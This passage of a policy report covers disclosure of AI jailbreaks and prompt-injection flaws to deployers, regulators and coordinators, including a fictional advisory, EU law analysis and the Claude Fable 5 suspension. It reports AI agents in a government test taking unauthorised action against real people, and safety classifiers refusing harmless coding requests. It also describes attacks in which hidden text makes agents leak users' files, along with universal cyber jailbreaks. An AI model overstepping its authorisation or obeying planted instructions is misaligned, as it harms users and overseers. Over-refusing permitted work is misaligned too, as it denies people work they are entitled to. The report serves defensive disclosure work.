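| Developer | Cloud platform | The developer has fixed its own service and considers the matter closed |
| Cloud platform | Software vendor | The platform sells many models and leaves announcements to their developers |
| Software vendor | Hospital | The vendor has never told customers which model its product uses |
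| Hospital | Patients | The hospital can't tell whether the flaw affected anyone |

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July 2026, it could promise only that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would restore it "as quickly as possible", so deployers on those platforms could not tell from the announcement when their access would return. Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards with government officials for testing, but made no similar promise to deployers.

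Carnegie Mellon University warns that one model's flaw could recur in dozens of products. McIlvenny says CERT/CC, a coordinator, can publish notes to alert the companies and users affected. But deployers can only recognise that a note applies to them if they know which model they depend on.

### Why deployers need to know about a fixed flaw

Some deployers don't receive the fix. Many pin a dated version of a model so that updates don't disrupt their product. If the developer retrains the model, the pinned version keeps the flaw. Adding a classifier instead can protect pinned versions too, but only if the developer applies it to them. Deployers that run their own copy of released weights have to install any fix themselves.

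Some of the model's users will have relied on the safeguard that failed. A school, for example, might let pupils use a chatbot because the developer blocks sexual content. If that protection failed for six weeks, the school may need to check its records and speak to parents, even if the developer has since fixed the problem.

The fix can also cause new problems. For example, after Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifier, more harmless coding requests were blocked. A small increase in false refusals matters to a product that sends many requests. If a coding agent needs 200 harmless requests to finish a task, and the block rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of tasks with at least one blocked request rises from 18% to 63%, assuming the blocks are independent.

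If the developer fixes a jailbreak without announcing it, the deployer sees only more refusals or worse answers, and its engineers may spend days looking for a fault in their own code. A deployer can detect some silent changes by sending the model 200 fresh, harmless requests each day and counting the refusals. If the model normally refuses 1% of them, six or more refusals would occur by chance on about one day in 60. If the rate rose to 5%, the deployer would have a 94% chance of seeing at least six on the first day. This test would not reveal that a jailbreak had previously worked, so the deployer still wouldn't know to check its old records.

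### What a useful advisory contains

A deployer needs to know whether the flaw affects its product, what to do and how to check the result. The developer should also state what it is withholding and when it expects to release it, so that deployers don't mistake a short notice for a complete one. This fictional advisory covers a prompt injection flaw in Northfield AI's model Corvid 3.

| Item | Northfield AI advisory, 14 May |
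|---|---|
| Affected versions and products | All versions of Corvid 3, including pinned ones, on our API, in our apps and on cloud platforms. Downloaded copies of Corvid 3 Small are also affected. |
| Effect | Hidden text in a document could make an agent send a user's files to an outsider. |
| Exploitation | Our logs show attacks on three customers since 1 March, and we have contacted all three. We have no earlier logs. |
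| What we changed | On 12 May we added a classifier that checks documents for all hosted versions on our own services. Cloud platforms will add it by 19 May. |
| Side effects | The classifier blocks 0.6% of harmless documents in our tests. The previous safeguards blocked 0.2%. |
| What to do | Turn off automatic file sending until your platform has the classifier. Check files sent since 1 March. If you run a downloaded copy, require a person to approve every transfer. |
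| How to test | Submit the harmless test document from our support page, which the classifier should block. Then run a sample of your ordinary documents. |
| Remaining risk | The original attack failed in 300 attempts. New variants succeeded in 2 of 500. |
| Withheld | The attack text and method, until 12 August. We will publish an independent retest by 28 May. |

The harmless test document follows a practice from antivirus software, whose makers agree to detect the harmless EICAR test file as if it were a virus. A deployer can use the document to check that the safeguard is switched on, without handling a real attack. This check doesn't measure how well the safeguard stops new attacks, so the developer also has to report its own test results.

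### How developers announce fixes now

Anthropic's post about Fable 5 is one of the clearest public notices of a fixed bypass. It doesn't print the prompt, but it names the model, describes the effect, explains the new classifier and warns about false refusals. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but didn't give the number of attempts. It also didn't say whether anyone had misused the technique or how deployers could test their own products. The circumstances were unusual because Anthropic had to explain why a suspended model was returning.

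OpenAI has described some fixes, including its one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, in public accounts of its work with government testers. Customers could not tell from CERT/CC's note on the Inception jailbreak exactly what each company had changed or when. Nobody can reliably list the developers that fix jailbreaks without announcing it, because those fixes leave no public record.

Developers already have several ways to send notices, but most of them serve other purposes.

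| Channel | What a deployer can learn | Limitation for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Security bulletin | The flaw, the affected products and the remedy | Developers may reserve bulletins for conventional security flaws |
| System-card update | How safeguards performed in tests | Deployers have to find the change in a long document |
| Changelog | When a model or feature changed | The developer may leave out classifier updates |
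| Status page | Whether the service is working | A jailbroken model keeps running normally |
| CVE record | Which versions of a product have a vulnerability | Many jailbreaks don't qualify |
| Inventory of AI components | Which products contain a model | It identifies who needs a warning but doesn't send one |

OpenAI promises a public page listing confirmed CVEs in its products, with advisories linked from the CVE records. Its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, so a deployer that relied on this page would not learn about them.

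An inventory of AI components extends the software bill of materials, a formal list of the components in a product. For a hosted model, the inventory would need to record the dated version, the host and the safeguards in use. A software vendor could then search for "Corvid 3" and find every product that needed a warning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(b) is the closest the AI Act comes to a general duty to inform deployers. It took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, and requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to businesses that intend to build AI systems on them, and to keep it up to date. The Act calls these businesses "providers of AI systems" and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished system. The software vendor in the example above would therefore be entitled to the information,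 but the hospital would not.

The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires that the information let these businesses understand the model's "capabilities and limitations" and meet their own legal duties. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence and, where applicable, training data. The list doesn't mention vulnerabilities, safeguards or fixes.

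A business could argue that a broken safeguard is a limitation the developer must disclose. The argument is stronger for businesses building high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Article 15 requires providers to design such systems to resist attempts to alter their output. Providers will struggle to do this if the developer hides a known prompt injection. But Article 53 sets no deadline for telling businesses about a new flaw, and it lets developers protect trade secrets.

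Article 53(2) exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, unless the model poses systemic risk. Businesses that run their own copies of such models may therefore have no right to this information, even though they need warnings most because the developer can't fix their copies.

### Whether a model is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

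The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 distinguishes software that people obtain and run from software they only access remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Remotely accessed software is not a product unless it supports one. The guidance isn't binding, but another law firm, Jones Day (2026), expects market authorities to consult it.

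A remote service counts as part of a product if the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The CRA could therefore cover a hosted model when people use it through the developer's installed app, but not when they use the same model in a browser. The table applies these definitions to common cases.

| How people use the model | Likely position under the CRA |
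|---|---|
| In a browser, or through an API alone | Not a product |
| In the developer's installed app, which can't work without it | Part of the product |
| In another company's installed app, through an API | The app is a product; the model is probably not part of it |
| As weights the developer sells for download | Unclear |
| As free weights under an open-source licence | Usually outside the CRA, unless the developer uses them to make money |

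Weights are hard to classify because the CRA defines software as computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* describes code as instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after translation. Weights are numbers that another program uses in its calculations, so a bare file of weights might not qualify. A download that also includes the program is easier to treat as software.

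The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can apply even to free software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that such software can count as on the market if its supplier uses it to make money from other products or services.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers cloud services. Taylor Wessing treated cloud-hosted recruitment software as a product because it connected to company databases. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) exclude standalone cloud software, and the later guidance supports that view. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

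### What manufacturers must tell users

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026. Article 14(8), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also requires them to inform affected users and "where appropriate all users". Where necessary, they must explain what users can do to limit the harm. Jones Day notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

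From 11 December 2027, Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will also require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including a description of the flaw, the affected product, the impact, the severity and the remedy. In justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch.

These duties probably don't cover every jailbreak. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) calls it "a real question" whether prompt injection fits the CRA, which mentions AI only when referring to the AI Act. The law firm CMS summarises the CRA's definition of a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that steals files fits both this definition and the CVE program's well, but a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions fits them poorly.

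The CRA also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever maintains it, unless the maintainer already knows. If a downloaded model counts as a component, an app maker would have to report vulnerabilities it finds in the model to the developer, but a developer that gave the weights away might have no duty to warn app makers.

### People whose personal data a model reveals

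A model may reveal personal data about someone who has never used it. Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify affected people without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Article 33 covers notice to the authorities.

If a hosted agent leaks a hospital's files, the hospital is normally responsible for telling its patients. A developer that processes the files on the hospital's behalf must alert the hospital without undue delay. If a model repeats personal details from its training data, it is less clear whether this counts as a breach under the GDPR. The developer may also have no way to contact the people concerned.

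If a finder extracts 40 email signatures, the developer can write to those 40 people and explain what appeared, what it has blocked and how they can object to further use of their data. It can't identify everyone else whose details the same method might extract, so it should also publish a notice with a contact address. Staff should check who is asking before answering questions about a named person, because the answer could reveal private information. The finder should send the details to the developer securely and then delete their copy, unless the authorities need it.

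### Warning deployers without teaching the attack

A message sent to every deployer is almost public. If 1,000 deployers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The developer should therefore assume that attackers will read the message, and should leave out the attack prompt and any description detailed enough to recreate it.

As with public disclosure, the developer should warn deployers before it has a fix if the warning would help them protect themselves, as it often would against prompt injection. For a weapons jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer should usually wait until it has a fix. The CRA allows similar discretion. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers should decide whom to inform based on risk, and they do not have to disclose the vulnerability publicly.

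Keeping a flaw secret protects deployers less when attackers already know about it. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 software vulnerabilities with known exploits, in which the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The share exploited by the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. Because the analysis leaves out vulnerabilities without known exploits, these figures overstate the risk from a typical vulnerability, and they may not apply to jailbreaks. They are still a reason for developers to check their logs for misuse before deciding to delay telling deployers. If developers find attacks that deployers can stop, they should send deployers the protective steps that day and the full advisory after the fix.

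## What governments and coordination centres do

A developer that finds attacks in its logs may have to tell the authorities as well as its customers. Public bodies can pass on warnings, test models themselves, require developers to report incidents, or stop a developer from offering a model. Developers and finders are likely to be less open with an agency that can act against them.

| Role | What the body does about a flaw | Main examples | Can it order a developer to act? |
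|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Passes the report to those affected and publishes a notice | CERT/CC; CISA | No |
| Tester | Looks for flaws and checks fixes | CAISI; UK AISI | No |
| Rule-maker | Decides what developers must report, and when | EU; California; New York | Yes, through legislation |
| Enforcer | Investigates, fines or restricts | US Commerce Department; European Commission; state attorneys general | Yes |

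Some institutions combine these roles. CAISI, the US testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls on Claude Fable 5. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers on disclosure but is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

### How CERT/CC handles a flaw in a model

Finders can report a flaw through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for vulnerability cases, or through FLARE-AI, which can forward reports to it. The case then goes through four steps:

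1. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), both part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, review the report and decide whether to take it on.
2. CERT/CC opens a private case in VINCE and invites the developers whose models may have the flaw.
3. The developers and the finder exchange evidence. Each developer can state whether the flaw affects it and what it has done.
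4. CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note. Its general policy is to publish about 45 days after the initial report, with or without a fix, though it can choose another date.

AISIRT contributes knowledge of how AI systems fail and which other products may share a weakness. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reviewers will look across vendors and integrators, the companies that build models into larger products. The reviewers can then issue CVE identifiers. CERT/CC can also publish a note on a flaw that never receives an identifier, as it did for Cylance's malware detector. Notes are therefore useful for jailbreaks, which often fall outside the CVE program.

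CERT/CC can't order a developer to fix anything, and it sees only what participants choose to share. Its main leverage is that it can publish without the developer's agreement. In the Inception case, it listed DeepSeek's service among those vulnerable to the jailbreak, even though DeepSeek denied having a vulnerability.

### CISA and the clearinghouse ordered in June 2026

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to US civilian agencies, but not to AI developers. If a flaw made a model unsafe for government work, CISA could order agencies to disconnect the model but could not require the developer to fix the flaw. CISA relies on companies to cooperate, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities.

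President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm any found, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

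Jailbreaks fall outside that description. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a bug in a bank's software, the clearinghouse has a clear role in getting the bug fixed, but the order gives it none in fixing the model. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could agree to handle both kinds of report, but a finder should not assume that it will.

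The order also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That wording does not limit powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict a model that was already on sale.

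### How government testers report what they find

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) look for flaws themselves, under voluntary agreements with developers. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute's two purposes are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

In 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. The testers reported what they found, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these reports led OpenAI to repair the product, correct how it enforced its rules, or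 retrain its classifiers.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it much closer access than an outside finder normally gets. UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access makes the results harder to interpret. An attacker would have none of it, so the hours UK AISI needed to find a jailbreak are not a good estimate of how long an attacker would take.

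The jailbreak UK AISI found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol also enabled long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

The public learned about these findings from summaries in OpenAI's system cards. This leaves the developer to describe its own failures, but OpenAI did report unfavourable results, including that UK AISI could not verify the final fix for GPT-5.5. Testers also publish some of their own work. In February 2026, UK AISI described a new automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. UK AISI and CAISI have also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

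CAISI's work with OpenAI covered the security of a whole product. CAISI staff thought the two ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were useless to attackers until they combined them with an attack on the model. A team that tested only the software, or only the model, could have missed the danger.

The NCSC has mainly contributed advice. In September 2025, it and UK AISI set out principles for bounty programs that reward people for bypassing safeguards, and for channels where people can disclose a bypass without a promised reward. Professional Security reports that the two agencies drew on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software disclosure. They recommend that programs have a clear scope and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agencies left several questions open, including how to judge a bypass when nobody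 knows where deployers use the model.

### Duties to report serious incidents

All of these arrangements are voluntary for developers. The EU and some US states also require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
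| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death after someone steals model weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | A new state office |

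Makers of high-risk AI systems will have a similar duty under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

These laws mostly require reports of harm rather than flaws. If a finder shows that a universal jailbreak produces weapons instructions but nobody has used it, the developer usually doesn't have to report it. The developer may have only a few days to file a report if someone uses that jailbreak to shut down a power grid. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have triggered any of these duties, since no one has publicly linked it to an attack.

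Limiting the reporting duty to incidents that cause harm spares regulators thousands of reports of trivial jailbreaks, but it also means they learn little about near misses. It would be sensible to extend the duty to universal jailbreaks that work on the most dangerous subjects, whether or not anyone has misused them. California already lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents, which is useful for people who find vulnerabilities.

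### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's response to the Fable 5 bypass did not rely on any of these reporting duties. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had to withdraw both within three days.

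The dates below come mainly from Anthropic. The times on 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and the AI news site ActuIA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials about his researchers' bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington | The government tells Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic |
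| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

The directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to CNAS, the US had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

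#### Anthropic's account

On 12 June, Anthropic said it was complying with the directive but had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the directive, and it said other models, including GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed.

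By 30 June Anthropic had tested several weaker models and got the same result. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. In Anthropic's view, the technique bypassed only this extra caution and did not give access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique.

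Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought well of the safeguards that were in place when another part restricted the model.

#### The administration's account

The administration said it acted on national security grounds because hostile actors might get past the models' safeguards. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

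When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. His statement explained the outcome only in general terms, without specifying what officials had feared the bypass could do or what evidence changed their minds.

#### Amazon's account

Most of Amazon's account comes from unnamed people. Two sources familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic, and that Jassy raised the matter on a call already scheduled on another subject. The researchers had described their technique as giving users information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon's spokesperson said the company doesn't share details of its discussions with the government.

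An earlier Fortune (2026) article said it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Politico had quoted a source who said the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon may therefore have volunteered a warning about another company's product or responded to a government request. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for comments before the call, but they suggest different motives.

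#### What is still in dispute

| Question | Anthropic | Administration | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Minor, with nothing that weaker models couldn't do | A threat to national security | Useful for a cyberattack |
| What evidence did the government give Anthropic? | A verbal description, and a letter that did not specify the concern | No public details; it called the source highly credible | Says, through sources, that it notified Anthropic itself |
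| How much warning did Anthropic get? | 90 minutes, according to a source | Hours of talks | No public account |
| How many jailbreaks did officials hear about? | One, as far as it understood | No public figure | Discusses only its own |

The number of jailbreaks matters because companies other than Amazon may also have complained. The Decoder cites reports that executives from other technology companies joined Jassy in raising concerns, and CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. If officials had evidence that Anthropic never saw, Anthropic's tests of Amazon's report would address only part of the officials' case.

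Anthropic has published the better evidence on severity. It named the models it tested, so others with access to the report could repeat the comparison. But all of this evidence, including CAISI's opinion, came through Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who disputed that the report described a jailbreak, read it at Anthropic's request. She may still be right, but neither side has published an assessment by someone it did not choose.

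The directive was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic could have checked nationality, an American criminal could have continued to use the bypass while a German hospital lost its access. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 and other models throughout the suspension. The strongest argument for acting quickly was that nobody yet knew what the technique could make a model as capable as Mythos 5 do. This could justify a short pause for testing, but officials would need to say what they were testing and what result would end the pause.

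### How the threat of suspension changes reporting

A finder who reports a jailbreak normally expects the developer to fix it. After June 2026, they also have to consider that the report might lead to a government order that cuts off all the model's users. Some finders will tell only the developer, or nobody, to avoid that. Others may exaggerate their findings, because a government order attracts far more attention than a bounty payment.

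Competitors have a stronger reason to exaggerate. A company could report a jailbreak of a rival's model just before a product launch or share sale, and gain customers while the model was offline. Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market debut at the time. Amazon had mixed incentives, because it develops its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted for commercial advantage, but officials could not easily have told if it had.

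If a tester's findings could lead to a ban, developers may learn less about their own flaws. UK AISI was able to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours partly because OpenAI showed it how the safeguards worked. A developer would be less willing to share that information if it risked a ban. Developers might also tighten classifiers until they block a lot of harmless work, or write stricter confidentiality terms to keep finders from contacting officials.

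The clearest change so far has been in the other direction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit the suspension with pushing Anthropic to open its cyber jailbreak program. One developer's reaction is limited evidence, but it suggests that governments can improve reporting by ensuring that developers face consequences if they have no credible reporting channel. Requiring such a channel could have the same effect with less damage.

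The consequences of reporting a vulnerability are unpredictable, as the cases of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 show. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI still launched it. Amazon found what Anthropic called a narrow bypass in Fable 5, and the government took the model offline. There are reasons to treat the two cases differently. OpenAI had worked on the known jailbreaks before launch, whereas Fable 5 was already public, and Anthropic considered its underlying model better at hacking than any other. But the reports also reached officials in very different ways. A technical team studied the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks for weeks, while a chief executive described the Fable 5 bypass to the White House by phone.

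Aviation regulators faced a similar conflict because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports on the FAA's behalf and removed names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Governments could offer AI developers similar terms. Evidence that a developer submits about a jailbreak of its own model would not by itself justify a penalty, but concealing a severe jailbreak would.

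### CNAS's proposal for a standing process

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to handle jailbreak incidents through a permanent process. The two agencies would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also test each reported jailbreak on several developers' models, judge its severity, coordinate information-sharing within the government and authorise public disclosure.

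The most valuable part of this work is testing other models before deciding how to respond. In the Fable 5 case, officials could have given Amazon's prompts to CAISI on 11 June and asked it to check whether GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model produced the same results. A few days of tests on harder targets could have shown whether the technique gave access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. If it did, restrictions would have been easier to defend, and if not, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while the model stayed available.

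One check may not be enough to justify a suspension. Suppose officials receive 50 alarming reports in a year, two of which describe jailbreaks severe enough to warrant one. If they acted on every report, 48 of the 50 suspensions would be unnecessary. Now suppose they use a test that correctly identifies 95% of the severe jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it would flag 1.9 severe cases and 2.4 minor ones, so more than half the suspensions would still be mistakes. If officials also required a second test with the same accuracy, and the two tests' errors were independent, mistaken suspensions would fall to about one every eight years, and 90% of severe jailbreaks would still be caught. UK AISI would be a natural choice for a second opinion on the largest developers' models.

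CNAS leaves several important details open:

- **Time limits.** A process without deadlines could leave a dangerous jailbreak unfixed, or keep a model offline while agencies argued. Officials could have three days for a first assessment and ten for a full one, for instance.
- **Evidence for the developer.** Anthropic says it got a verbal description and a letter that did not specify the concern. A developer needs the prompts and results to fix the flaw or contest the finding.
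- **The person who decides.** CNAS says the process would inform the government's decision but not make it. A president or cabinet secretary could therefore still act on a phone call. Officials who depart from the technical assessment should have to give written reasons.
- **Permission to publish.** If "authorise" means that finders need approval before they can publish, the government could suppress a report that embarrassed it or a favoured company. It should be able to ask for a delay, but not to veto publication indefinitely.

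A standing process would also need enough skilled staff to test several developers' models at short notice, and those developers' permission. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to government testers. That would help, although a tester that relied on one developer's resources might struggle to judge that developer's models, or its rivals', impartially.

### Whether an agency that carries out attacks can be trusted with a jailbreak

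The NSA protects some US government systems and breaks into foreign ones. It has a clear reason to be in CNAS's process, because it knows what skilled attackers can already do and can judge how much a jailbreak would add to their abilities. But a finder who sends the NSA a working attack may wonder whether the agency will help fix the flaw or keep the attack for its own use.

The NSA kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for years before outsiders obtained it and published it in April 2017. The following month attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Later that year the White House published the rules US agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret. The NSA provides the secretariat for that process. A jailbreak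 may not meet the rules' definition of a vulnerability.

A government's temptation to keep a flaw secret depends on the type of flaw. The NSA has little need for a jailbreak that makes an American model explain cyberattacks, since it can arrange access to a version with fewer safeguards. Prompt injection and data extraction flaws are more tempting to keep secret. An attack that makes an AI assistant forward someone's files would be useful against a foreign ministry whose staff relied on that assistant, and would stop working if the developer fixed the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret would leave every other user exposed. That would be especially hard to justify for a hosted model, because the developer could protect them all at once.

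The alternatives also have some ties to intelligence and defence work. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, is a research centre sponsored by the US Defense Department. The NCSC is part of GCHQ. UK AISI is part of a civilian ministry, but it works with the NCSC. CERT/CC has the advantage of a long public record of reporting software vulnerabilities to the companies that can fix them.

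Any recipient also has to keep the details of the attack secure. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later described security improvements and the work that remained. The incident shows that a specialist government tester can lose control of dangerous work, although it did not involve a leak of jailbreaks. The institute deserves credit for publishing an account of the failure.

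Under the safest arrangement, finders would send reports to a civilian body, such as CERT/CC or CAISI, which would have to give the developer the full evidence within a day. The NSA could help judge severity once the developer had the report, because the agency could then no longer keep the flaw to itself. The rules should also forbid any agency from using a reported flaw in its own operations or asking the developer to delay a fix for that purpose, and an inspector general should check the records. Without those guarantees, anyone who discovers a prompt injection should send it to the developer first and tell the government afterwards.

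## Disclosures since 2022, from first notice to publication

Few disclosures of model flaws have a dated public record, but the six below do, at least in part. Where only the month of the notice is public, the table gives a range of days.

| Flaw | Found | Developer told | First reply | Fixed | Published | Days from notice to publication | Withheld at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
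| Prompt injection in GPT-3 | 3 May 2022 | 3 May 2022 | Within 30 minutes | No fix | 22 September 2022 | 142 | Nothing known |
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | Date not public | Before publication | 28 November 2023 | 90 | Nothing about the method |
| Extraction of part of a model's parameters | October 2023 | December 2023 | Date not public | 3 March 2024 at OpenAI, slightly earlier at Google | 11 March 2024 | 71–101 | Size of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
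| Time Bandit jailbreak of ChatGPT | November 2024 | 16 December 2024, by CERT/CC | Referral to Bugcrowd, after the finder's own approach | Before publication, according to CERT/CC | 30 January 2025 | 45 | Exact prompts |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | January 2025 | Date not public | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 131–161 | Nothing known |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | Not public | October 2025 | Automated reply only | Not known | 3 August 2026 | 276–306 | The technique and the dangerous details |

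### Prompt injection in GPT-3 (2022)

Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety company, found that instructions planted in a text could override the task GPT-3 was supposed to perform on it. He emailed OpenAI the same day and got a confirmation within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day, and on 19 May it suggested ways to reduce the risk. Its timeline lists no further contact with OpenAI.

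According to Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), the report stayed private until Riley Goodside demonstrated the flaw on Twitter in September. By 16 September, pranksters had used the flaw to derail a GPT-3 Twitter bot, and Willison (2022) linked to the news that day. Cefalu released his report on 22 September. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), he said he did so because of the news coverage and the use of the attack "in the wild".

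OpenAI acknowledged the report quickly, but the flaw was still there months later because GPT-3 had no quick fix, as Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains. The embargo didn't help businesses building on GPT-3 prepare, because they didn't know about the flaw. Without being shown the examples, those businesses could have been warned early not to let the model act on text from strangers.

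Prompt injection still has no general fix. EchoLeak, three years later, relied on the same weakness.

### Training data from ChatGPT (2023)

Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed on 11 July 2023 that an unusual kind of request made ChatGPT depart from its normal style and produce long stretches of unrelated text. His team recognised the text as training data on 31 July, when they found the same passages in a public dataset. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, they sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published after a standard 90-day period.

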